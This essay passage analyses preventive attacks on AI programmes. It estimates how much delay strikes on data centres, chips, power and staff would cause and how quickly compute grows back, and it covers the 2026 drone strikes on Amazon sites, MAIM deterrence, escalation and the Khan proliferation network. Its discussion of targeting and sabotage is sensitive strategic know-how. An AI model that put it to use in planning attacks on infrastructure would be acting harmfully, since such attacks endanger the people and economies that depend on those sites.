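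Coe argues that containment became harder to sustain through the 1990s. Sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis and turned opinion abroad against the United States. The Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy civilian goods, allowed Saddam to reward Russia, France and China with contracts, and their support for enforcement weakened. American officials had expected a coup to end the policy, but by 1996 Saddam had broken or driven out the CIA-backed opposition groups. Meanwhile, Iraq's army decayed, which made a war look easier.

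Coe found only one study that used pre-war information to estimate the costs of both containment and war. It put containment at $300 billion to $700 billion and war at $100 billion to $870 billion. These ranges overlap too much to show which option was cheaper. Coe argues that the decision depended on what the people in power believed, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the public willing to accept a war many officials already favoured. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any decision would fit some belief within those ranges.

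The comparison also relies on the lock-in assumption. Officials who expected a war to end the expense of containing Iraq did not plan for an occupation that lasted until 2011. By 2003 Iraq had no active nuclear programme, so containment had already worked when the United States went to war, partly to escape the expense of continuing it.

In the running example, a final war leaves the declining state 2.0 worse off than keeping the old terms for ever, while air strikes every ten periods leave it 2.30 worse off. A state that could conquer its rival, and was confident that the result would last, would therefore prefer the final war. It would choose repeated strikes only if each one delayed the rival by at least fourteen periods, and the rival's losses from the bombing would make a peaceful arrangement even harder to reach. As the target adapts and the delays shorten, a government that began with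 air strikes to avoid a larger war may find the larger war increasingly attractive.

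## What an attack on AI facilities could and could not stop

The attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran give a rough idea of how long a bombed nuclear programme takes to recover. AI has no comparable record, because no government has openly used force to stop a rival's AI development. To estimate the delay, we have to work out what a raid would do to each part of an AI programme.

### The parts of AI capability

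| Part | Can the owner copy it? | Does an attack on sites remove it? | How long does replacement take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, exactly | Only if every copy is at those sites | Hours or days from a surviving copy, months of training without one |
| Training methods | The written part | Rarely, since staff remember much of the rest | Little time while the staff survive |
| Skilled staff | No | Only if it kills them or drives them away | Years for the best researchers |
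| Chips | No | Yes | Months if someone will sell more, years if the owner must build chip plants |
| Power supply | No | Yes | Days for a damaged line, perhaps years for large transformers or a power station |

These times are only rough, because they depend on what the owner has in reserve and who will trade with it.

An attack on AI facilities is least effective against a finished model, and would probably be useless once the model's weights were backed up at another site. Developers also save unfinished weights at intervals during training, so a strike in the middle of a run destroys only the work done since the last copy left the site. An attack that comes early enough can still postpone a new model, because nobody can copy a model before it exists.

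Staff may be the hardest part of an AI laboratory to replace. Waldinger found that German universities suffered longer from losing scientists than from losing buildings, and the same might be true of AI laboratories. But a strike on a data centre would kill few researchers, since most work elsewhere. A surviving model might also do some of the lost engineers' work, which a bomb design cannot do, but it would need chips to run on.

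How quickly an owner could replace destroyed chips depends on whether it can still buy them. If it can, it needs a building, electricity and a delivery. In 2024 the American company xAI said it had built Colossus, a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, in 122 days inside an existing factory in Memphis. If nobody will sell to the owner, it has to make its own chips, which takes years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in making advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. A country with less experience, or without access to the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, would need longer.

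### Running a model and training the next one

An attack that leaves the weights intact can still weaken a rival, because a model cannot run without compute. If the rival can run 100,000 copies of its best model at once and an attack destroys nine-tenths of its chips, it can still run 10,000. That is probably enough to help its scientists design a weapon, if that was what the declining state feared, but if the fear was that the model would transform the rival's economy, the attack has removed most of the threat until the rival gets more chips.

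The rival can also choose which work to give up. Suppose the military project that worries the attacker uses a fifth of the rival's chips. The rival could lose up to four-fifths of its chips and still run the project at full size by reassigning surviving chips from banks, film studios and chatbots. An attack on half the country's data centres might therefore wreck its online services without delaying the project.

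Moving chips to many small sites, with a few hundred at each, works much better for running the current model than for training its successor. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks or months. A raid on the largest data centres would therefore most likely leave the rival with its current model, but with fewer copies running and a later successor.

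### How quickly compute grows back

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

If deliveries keep doubling about every nine months, the total stock of compute will too, so the owner will receive about as much compute in the next nine months as it has now. If an attack destroyed all of the owner's compute today but deliveries continued, the owner would be back at its present level in about nine months.

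The delay is shorter if the rival's goal requires more compute than the rival already has. If the attack destroys a share x of the rival's compute, and the goal requires X times what the rival had before the attack, the delay is 9 × log₂(1 + x/X) months.

| Share of chips destroyed | Goal needs today's stock | Goal needs twice as much | Goal needs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.3 months | 2.9 months | 1.5 months |
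| Nine-tenths | 8.3 months | 4.8 months | 2.6 months |
| All | 9.0 months | 5.3 months | 2.9 months |

A rival that needs four times its present stock has not yet received most of the chips it will use, so destroying the ones it has makes little difference. In the earlier example, with one-year periods and δ at 0.9, a nine-month delay is worth about 0.22 to the declining state, far less than the 1.5 it would lose by attacking. Such a strike would be worthwhile only if the state lost very little by attacking or if a few months could decide the contest.

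The table uses a worldwide growth rate, and a particular country's rate may be higher or lower. It also assumes that the country has somewhere to install new chips and that sellers keep delivering them. If deliveries stopped, the country would have to rely on better methods to get more out of its remaining chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a country that lost half its chips and could buy no more would need about eight months to recover its old training ability, and one that lost nine-tenths would need about 27 months. In practice, both would probably take longer, because researchers need chips to test new methods.

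Cutting off the supply of chips would therefore do much more lasting harm than destroying a data centre. But the most important chip plants are in Taiwan and supply customers around the world, so a state that destroyed them would also cut off its own supply and that of its allies.

Compute is concentrated enough to be a tempting target. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, at 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). One successful attack on a site of that size could destroy more compute than many countries have. But the attacker's advantage may not last. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a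 year*, 2026). Even an attack that destroyed 78% of that capacity would have returned it to its level of a year earlier.

### What happened when drones hit data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third strike landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it worked for the American military.

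Amazon divides its UAE network into three zones so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. Drones knocked out two at the same time. Engineers usually plan for accidents, which seldom hit two separate sites on the same day, but an attacker can choose to hit several at once.

About 60 of Amazon's services in the region went down at first, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that the water used to put out fires caused more damage. *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* (Moho Amer, 2026) reports that Amazon had fully restored three services by 3 March, but more than a dozen others were still disrupted. The disruption continued on 11 March, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes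 Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 24 March Amazon confirmed another disruption in Bahrain after drone attacks and said it was helping customers move to its servers elsewhere in the world, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

Physical repairs to the Amazon sites that Iran struck took weeks, while customers whose data survived could move to another country much sooner, as we would expect when information has been copied. But these were general cloud sites, and an ordinary customer needs only a small part of one. A developer that lost its main training site would have great difficulty finding another of the same size standing idle, so the quick moves by Amazon's customers are little evidence of how soon a large training run could restart. Iran was also not trying to stop anyone's AI development, so we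 can't tell from these strikes how much harm a campaign with that aim would do.

### The case for threatening to attack

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect great powers to fear for their survival if one rival alone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. They therefore expect other states to use force to prevent it, with cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on the chips and power plants needed for training.

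Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They named it after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They argue that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers because large AI projects are so easy to sabotage. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make attacks unnecessary, since a government that expects others to ruin any bid for dominance has no reason to make one. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see what goes on inside them.

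MAIM avoids part of the problem of surviving knowledge because it targets a model that nobody has trained yet, so there are no copies to find. The attacker only needs to keep sabotaging the training. Like the Begin doctrine, MAIM is therefore a policy of repeated strikes, and it deters a rival only if the rival believes that the attacker will detect each new attempt and be able to stop it. The attacker must also act before the rival finishes the model and copies it.

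Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers the options from the American side in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at a human level across a wide range of tasks. Stokes asks what the United States and China would do if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting when it will arrive. A state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026), and adds that conventional bombs can destroy data centres.

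The report's recommendation is fairly modest, despite the headline of Wilkins's article. Stokes wants the government to run an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and the exercise could just as well persuade officials not to intervene. Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*, an article on the French site Developpez.com.

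Other parts of Stokes's analysis weaken the case for striking. AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence without sacrificing too much. It is also unclear whether China is trying to build AGI in the way that American companies are. Stokes thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but may never become the main goal of Chinese AI. In that case, the United States could bomb Chinese facilities over a programme that didn't exist in the form it feared, as it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that were not there.

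### Can an attacker see what to hit?

Although a large data centre is hard to hide, its owner can easily conceal what it is used for. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, Miles Brundage doubts that anything visible from outside can, by itself, show whether a site's computing power is doing civilian or military work. The same chips could be training a dangerous new model or answering everyday questions. An attacker would therefore have to bomb on suspicion or destroy far more than the project it feared. Stokes adds that AGI may emerge gradually, with no observable moment when one side has it and the other doesn't.

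Secret training runs on existing chips would be a serious difficulty for a policy of deterrence. In Debs and Monteiro's model, deterring a cheap programme required a detection rate above 99%. Satellites would probably find a new data centre, which is expensive and conspicuous. But a government that reassigned chips it already had would spend little extra and leave almost nothing for a satellite to see.

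Better monitoring could help. Stokes recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced models, and has said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify an attack. Brundage suggests accounting for compute. A chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second, so if a country can show what most of its chips have been doing, outsiders can estimate how much computing power is left for a secret project. The country would have to cooperate, and it is less likely to do so if it expects the other side to use the information to choose targets. Iran gave roughly this reason for keeping inspectors out in 2026.

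Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the arrival of AGI is less dangerous than the long period in which governments can't tell how close their rivals are to it. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Brundage disagrees, since companies in a hurry are already cutting corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open. A faster race in secret would leave governments just as uncertain and give them less time to check.

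### Dispersal and its price

A government that expects an attack will try to make it less useful to the attacker. Karl Mueller, in another paper in Kreps and colleagues' volume, lists defences including concealing facilities, reinforcing them, keeping duplicates with allies and preparing to rebuild quickly. Copying the weights and written methods to several sites is one of the cheapest of these measures, while building duplicate data centres is one of the most expensive.

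Mueller points out that the owner has to pay for most defences in advance, and that heavy security and duplication may slow its own AI development. Mueller adds that a partial defence may be worth little, because an attacker can look for whatever weak points remain. Strengthening data centres, for example, may not help if the power lines that supply them are the weak point.

Supporters of MAIM can partly answer the objection about dispersal, because a threat can slow a rival even if nobody carries it out. Suppose a developer spreads its chips over ten sites instead of one, and the longer connections and extra security make its next training run take six months instead of five. The threat has delayed the developer by a month without an attack, but an actual attack would now be less effective because the attacker would have to find and hit ten sites.

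Unlike dispersal, putting data centres far from cities and opening them to outsiders would make them easier to attack. This advice follows from the logic of MAIM, in which each side stays safe by letting the other keep the ability to stop it. But either side would gain by hiding some of its chips while the other remained exposed, and chips are much easier to hide than missile silos. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States do nearly the reverse of what MAIM requires. Under this strategy, it would strengthen its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

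### Escalation

Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, an open attack by one on the other's data centres would risk nuclear war. Israel did not face that risk when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that either country would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. It adds that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and it might do so again if a rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if there were clear evidence that the rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

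Covert sabotage seems safer, and Stokes may be right that it would often go without major retaliation. Mueller explains that a missile strike leaves little doubt about who launched it, but the victim of a cyberattack may not know whom to punish, or may be unable to prove who was responsible. Some attacks on AI would require very little money, so a government might try one even if success were unlikely. In the delay calculation, even a delay of a few weeks is worthwhile when K is close to zero.

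Minor sabotage could therefore be common even if war is rare, but it would probably achieve less than its supporters hope. If the victim discovers that someone has corrupted a training run, it can restart from an earlier saved copy and fix the weakness. Governments may also disagree about what counts as minor. The attacker may see a ruined training run as a setback of a few weeks, while the victim may see it as an act of war because it believed the run would decide its future security.

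*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to MAIM, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes a related suggestion, as one option to weigh against others: if the leading state's rivals become more confident that it would not use advanced AI to trample them, they may decide not to attack, even if they remain uneasy. Such reassurance faces the commitment problem that causes preventive war, since a leader that is restrained today can't prove that it will still be restrained when it is much stronger. But in the running example, reassurance doesn't have to remove all doubt. The rival gains 0.55 from a two-period delay and loses 0.5 by attacking, so an attack stops being worthwhile if the rival's expected loss from the power shift falls by about a tenth.

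### Copying the model instead of bombing it

An attack may also be unnecessary, because the declining state might be able to copy the knowledge instead. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. Mueller thinks China might also prefer copying. Its leaders could let American companies pay to find out what works, obtain the results through espionage and then try to put them to better use. A preventive attack would interrupt the research they hoped to copy.

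A state that expects to catch up soon has much less to gain from attacking. If it could copy the rival's model within a year of its completion and had enough chips to use it, its loss would last for one period instead of forever. In the running example, that loss is 0.29, compared with 2.88 for a permanent shift, so it would make no sense to lose 1.5 by attacking. If the state has far fewer chips than its rival, a stolen copy closes only part of the gap, and destroying some of the rival's compute may still look attractive.

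The leading state's rivals may be able to catch up at any time by stealing one file. Attacking their data centres would not remove a copy they had already made, but it would limit how widely they could use it.

### Would the shift be large enough to fight over?

James Fearon, whose 1995 article laid the foundations for this theory, questions the size of g, the loss that an attack is supposed to prevent. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to give one nuclear power much ability to take territory from another or to coerce it over vital interests. If so, a nuclear power would have little reason to launch a dangerous attack to stop a rival from getting AGI first.

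Fearon thinks experts often neglect the fact that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a country so much weaker than its enemies would have needed a powerful ally. By the same reasoning, economic growth or better drones would not let a state with AGI overrun a nuclear-armed rival, just as America's far larger economy and arsenal do not let it overrun North Korea.

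To change this, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all the other side's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts both. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads, and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, in an operation that nobody could rehearse in realistic conditions. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37%. The other side could also add decoys, move its weapons at random and improve its communications. A cyberattack would probably disable its command systems only temporarily. A missile shield would face similar problems, and a determined enemy could look for other ways to deliver a bomb.

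Fearon compares conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even with the weaker army. An increase in conventional strength therefore changes the bargain less than in Powell's model, where military strength alone determines each side's share.

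In the running example, suppose nuclear deterrence cuts the declining state's loss after the shift from 0.32 per period to 0.05. Stopping the rise permanently would then be worth 0.45 instead of 2.88. If the state loses 1.5 by attacking, the attack would not be worthwhile even if it worked perfectly, and attacking a nuclear power could easily lead to far greater losses.

Fearon accepts that AGI could change some important outcomes. Better targeting and cyberattacks might help a state take territory that matters less to its nuclear-armed opponent, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A side that could disable the other's military communications while protecting its own might have a large advantage until the other adapted. But turning new ideas into working weapons takes time, because factories have to build the weapons and armed forces have to learn to use them.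 Fearon is more worried that AGI would make it easier for individuals and small groups to use biological or chemical weapons, and for all sorts of actors to undermine trust through propaganda. An attack on one rival's data centres would do little to prevent either.

The argument covers nuclear powers, so it is less reassuring for a state without nuclear weapons or a reliable ally that has them. It may also understate what a nuclear power could lose without being invaded. A country that depended on its rival's AI for medicine, finance or software could face the kind of pressure that Fearon thought Iraq could have applied with Gulf oil. Fearon replies that a nuclear state can resist coercion over important enough matters by raising the risk of nuclear war. But that threat is hard to believe in a dispute about software prices, and a series of such disputes could add up to a serious loss.

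Leaders might also attack because they disagree with Fearon. Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI. A government that wrongly thought its rival would soon be able to launch a disarming first strike would have the same motive to attack as one that was right.

### When leaders are likely to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, RAND, 2025) provides a framework for judging when such beliefs would lead to war. It uses four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes from a later version of the paper. Three of them correspond closely to quantities in the delay calculation.

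| Variable in the framework | Counterpart in the delay calculation |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | The loss per period, g, and when it begins |
| How effective each preventive strategy would be | The delay, T |
| How much each preventive strategy would cost | The cost, K |
| Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable | No direct counterpart |

The fourth could affect the decision in two ways. A leader who thinks war will come anyway has less reason to see the losses from an attack as avoidable. And a leader who thinks the rival will use its power harshly will expect a larger loss from the shift.

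Burdette and Demelash find that the risk of preventive war is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these to arrive quickly and the first state to keep its lead. Leaders must also believe that force can prevent their relative decline without unacceptable consequences. Because this condition depends on what leaders expect, a government that overlooks the rival's copies, or assumes that destroying a data centre ends the programme, could meet all the conditions for attacking and still gain only a few months.

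Import AI infers from this that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become helps them prepare but may also make them more willing to attack. If so, they should hear just as much about how quickly a rival could recover from an attack.

After examining three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, even though a state about to fall behind has more to fear. Once AGI exists, leaders no longer have to guess whether it is possible or what it can do, and the state that has it may expect its new capabilities to make an attack easier and retaliation weaker. A state that is behind would be acting on a forecast and attacking a rival that could soon be much stronger.

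An attack would also be less likely to have lasting effects if its aim were to preserve a monopoly rather than prevent one. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has one leading project to disrupt, while a monopolist has to stop every rival that could train a similar model or steal a copy. It also has to keep stopping them as chips become more plentiful and better methods reduce the number needed.

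## Attacking one rival when many hold the capability

An attack on one state leaves every other holder of the same knowledge untouched. How much that matters depends on what the attacker fears. It may fear that someone will do terrible harm with a new capability, or that one particular rival will become strong enough to dictate terms to it.

### What removing one holder achieves

Suppose five states can make a weapon, and each has a 30% chance of causing a disaster with it, whatever the others do. The chance that all five avoid a disaster is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the risk of at least one disaster is 83%. An attack that permanently removes one of the states cuts that risk only to 76%. If that state had been the only holder, removing it would have cut the risk from 30% to zero.

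If n states hold the capability and each has a chance q of causing a disaster, removing one lowers the total risk by q(1 − q)^(n−1), which is the chance that the removed state would have caused a disaster and none of the others would have.

| Number of holders | Total risk before the attack | Total risk after it | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 30 |
| 2 | 51% | 30% | 21 |
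| 3 | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| 5 | 83% | 76% | 7 |
| 10 | 97% | 96% | 1 |

In the running example, an attack means a loss of 1.5 for the attacker. Removing a sole holder is then worthwhile when the attacker's loss from the disaster would exceed 5, but removing one of five holders is worthwhile only if that loss would exceed about 21.

An attacker that went on to remove all five would reduce the risk by more each time, from 7 percentage points with the first attack to 30 with the last. After three successful attacks, the risk would still be 51%. A government that ran out of money or public support at that point would have paid for most of the attacks but received less than half of the benefit.

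These numbers depend heavily on the 30% figure. If each of the five states has only a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 4.9%, and removing one state cuts it to 3.9%. That reduction is almost as large as removing a sole holder would bring, but about four-fifths of the risk remains. Some holders are also more dangerous than others. If one state has a 30% chance and the other four have 2% each, removing the most dangerous one cuts the total from 35% to 8%. The case for attacking one of many holders is strongest when that holder is much more reckless than the rest and the attacker can identify it.

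An attack can also change how the remaining states behave. If attacking one of the five frightened the other four, and each became 36% likely to cause a disaster instead of 30%, the total risk would return to 83%. If all five would use the weapon in the same crisis or not at all, removing one would not reduce the total risk.

### When one rival's strength is the danger

India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, even though China, which had fought a war with India in 1962, had been a nuclear power since 1964. A Pakistani bomb would still have changed what Pakistan could demand or risk in its disputes with India. Likewise, in the running example, the declining state loses 0.32 per period because one rival can demand more. A distant state with the same weapon but no quarrel with the declining state does not change that loss.

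Other holders matter more if they would also make demands on the declining state. Suppose two rivals would each take 0.16 per period from it once they had the weapon. Stopping one of them permanently is worth 1.44, slightly less than the 1.5 it costs. Stopping a single rival that would take the whole 0.32 is worth 2.88. Another holder could instead help the declining state by opposing the rival.

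Governments often fear both a particular rival and the weapon in anyone's hands, and do not separate the two fears. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials argued that a nuclear-armed Iraq could dominate the Gulf, and also that it might pass weapons to terrorists. Removing Saddam Hussein could prevent Iraq from dominating the Gulf, but it could do much less about terrorists, who might obtain a weapon elsewhere.

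### What war does for the states that stay out

In the two-state models, an attacker can accept heavy losses if its rival loses more. This is not enough when a third state stays out of the war, because the attacker's losses also weaken it relative to that state. Suppose the attacker has a strength of 40 and two other states have 30 each. If the attacker fights one of them and loses 10 while its opponent loses 20, it ends up with three times its opponent's strength but no lead over the third state.

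Motin (2024) finds this danger in three historical systems of three powers: the Hellenistic kingdoms of the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms, and China again in the sixth century. When one power suddenly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race to prey on it. Motin chose the cases to demonstrate the argument, so they can't show how often this happens. But they suggest that the attacker also runs the risk that the bystander may take more from the defeated rival than the attacker does.

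Bystanders can also help the target recover. If four other states have the design and each is independently 30% likely to send the target a copy, the chance that at least one does so is 76%. Even if an attacker destroyed every copy in the target country, a new copy from abroad would limit the delay to the time needed to rebuild the plants. Sending replacement machines or chips is harder, and suppliers don't always help, as Syria found after 2007.

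Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge. They add that wars can also spread capability, because people learn to use new technology in combat and take the skill elsewhere. Their example is drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. People linked to the cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training, but the attacks had begun to rise before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues say that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread this way so far. Even so, the fighting in a preventive war could train people whom the attacker would rather leave untrained.

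When a rival threatens several states, each may also prefer that another attack it. Suppose that stopping the rival is worth 2.88 to each state, and that whoever attacks loses 1.5. A state that faced the rival alone would attack. If several states have to decide separately and at the same time, then in the symmetric equilibrium each is indifferent between attacking and waiting, which requires a 52% chance (1.5/2.88) that none of the others attacks.

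| Number of threatened states | Chance that nobody attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 5 | 44% |

Having more potential attackers therefore makes an attack less likely. If each state gained only 1 from stopping the rival and an attacker lost 1.5 in the fighting, no state would attack alone, even though three states together would gain 3.

States can get around this by sharing the expense. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany paid most of what the United States spent on the 1991 Gulf War. But money can't compensate for everything in K, and the state that attacks will usually face most of the retaliation.

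### Models with three or more states

Theorists have built few formal models of war among three or more states. An early one, *Preventive War and the Balance of Power* (Niou and Ordeshook 1987), adds unequal growth rates to a game-theoretic model of the balance of power. Countries facing unequal growth in this model have several strategies, only some of which imply preventive war. A state that expects a rival to overtake it therefore does not have to fight, even though the model has no outside authority to protect it.

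Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, finds that three states may go to war even when they are fully informed and have no commitment problem. This challenges Fearon's starting point, that such states have no reason to fight, though Gallop finds that it holds for two states.

A simple example (not Gallop's own game) shows how this could happen. Three states divide a stake of 1. Any two that fight together are sure to defeat the third, and war destroys a tenth of the stake, so the winning pair shares 0.9. To prevent war, every pair would have to hold at least 0.9 beforehand. An even split gives each pair only about 0.67, and any other split leaves at least one pair with less. Some pair would therefore always gain by attacking the third state, unless war destroyed at least a third of the stake.

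In Powell's model, stopping the rival's rise removes the reason to fight. If Gallop is right, the link between a power shift and war is weaker. Three states might fight even when none is rising, and a successful attack on one rising state could leave the remaining states with a division that some of them want to overturn. In Krainin and Wiseman's model, however, more states do not always mean more war.

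At least one related model deals with AI, though it has only two players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with the United States and China choosing once between cooperation and sabotage. Cooperation would bring both the most economic growth, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and each addition makes the race less stable.

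The result can change when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as accidents, misuse and the spread of AGI to others. These dangers could lead the two states to cooperate on nonproliferation. Root treats other holders as a shared danger, not as players who could help one side or exploit a war. Even so, the result fits the many-holder calculation. If both leading states mainly fear what will happen once many others have AGI, bombing each other does little to reduce that danger, while keeping the technology from spreading helps them both.

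### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan built up Pakistan's enrichment programme with centrifuge designs he had taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s. He later sold the technology through a network of engineers and trading companies in several countries. He sold two centrifuges, the older P-1 and the more advanced P-2.

| Design | Known recipients |
|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuge | Iran, Libya, North Korea |
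| P-2 centrifuge | Iran, Libya, North Korea |
| Chinese warhead tested in 1966 | Pakistan, then Libya |
| Smaller, more advanced warheads | The Tinner family in Switzerland |

Libya got very little from the designs it received. According to the IAEA's 2008 report, Khan offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libyan officials turned it down as too demanding. Libya received P-1 design documents and some components in January 1991, but did not get a centrifuge to work until October 2000, after Khan's network had sold it 20 assembled machines. It then ordered 10,000 P-2 machines. Parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts. The network also gave Libya documents on designing and making a warhead. The IAEA found no sign that anyone in Libya had worked from them, and concluded that the country could not make the components.

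A list of everyone with a copy would therefore overstate how many states could soon build a bomb. In the many-holder calculation, Libya's chance of causing a nuclear disaster in 2003 was close to zero, whereas Iran had the engineers and industry to use its copies.

The number of copies was unknown. Salon (2005) quoted a senior official as saying that the network had prepared several sets of electronic drawings for the P-1 and P-2. Investigators had recovered one full set, from Libya, and did not know who had the others. The IAEA later reported that much of the network's sensitive information, including weapon design information, was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on.

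The most worrying files belonged to Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs, Swiss engineers who had worked with Khan. Swiss investigators seized their computers in 2004 and found more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted data. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright 2008) describes files containing designs for warheads smaller and more sophisticated than the one sold to Libya. These warheads would have fitted on Iranian or North Korean missiles, and both countries were struggling to make a warhead that small. Pakistani officials were shocked when the IAEA told them about the designs, which had to have come from Pakistan's own arsenal.

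The Swiss government ordered the files destroyed, but that could not eliminate any copies the Tinners had already sent to others or stored elsewhere. A senior IAEA official doubted that the family had been the only people with the designs, and the Tinners refused to tell the Swiss authorities where other copies might be. Khan might have known more, but Pakistan would not let the IAEA question him, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*.

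Even a cooperative state could not give investigators a complete account. Libya renounced its programme in December 2003 and gave inspectors unrestricted access, but it did not disclose its dealings with Khan before 1995. The IAEA learned of them only in 2007, from members of his network. Libya also handed over two boxes of microfiche from another supplier, with designs for plants to make reactor fuel and recover plutonium. The numbers on the boxes were not consecutive, which suggested that others were missing, but Libya said it had received only these two.

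If the United States had bombed Libya's nuclear sites in 2002, it could have destroyed the centrifuges and the workshop, but Khan, the Tinners and Iran would have kept their drawings. The network's suppliers worked from 13 countries, several of them American allies, and could have filled another customer's order. Iran had already received some of the equipment that Libya ordered in 1991, after Iranian scientists happened to see it in storage in Dubai.

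### How far behind the open models are

A developer who publishes an AI model's weights can spread it much more widely than Khan spread centrifuges, because anyone can then download, change and run the model. The best closed models, which people can use only through the developers' own services, are still more capable than these open-weight models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

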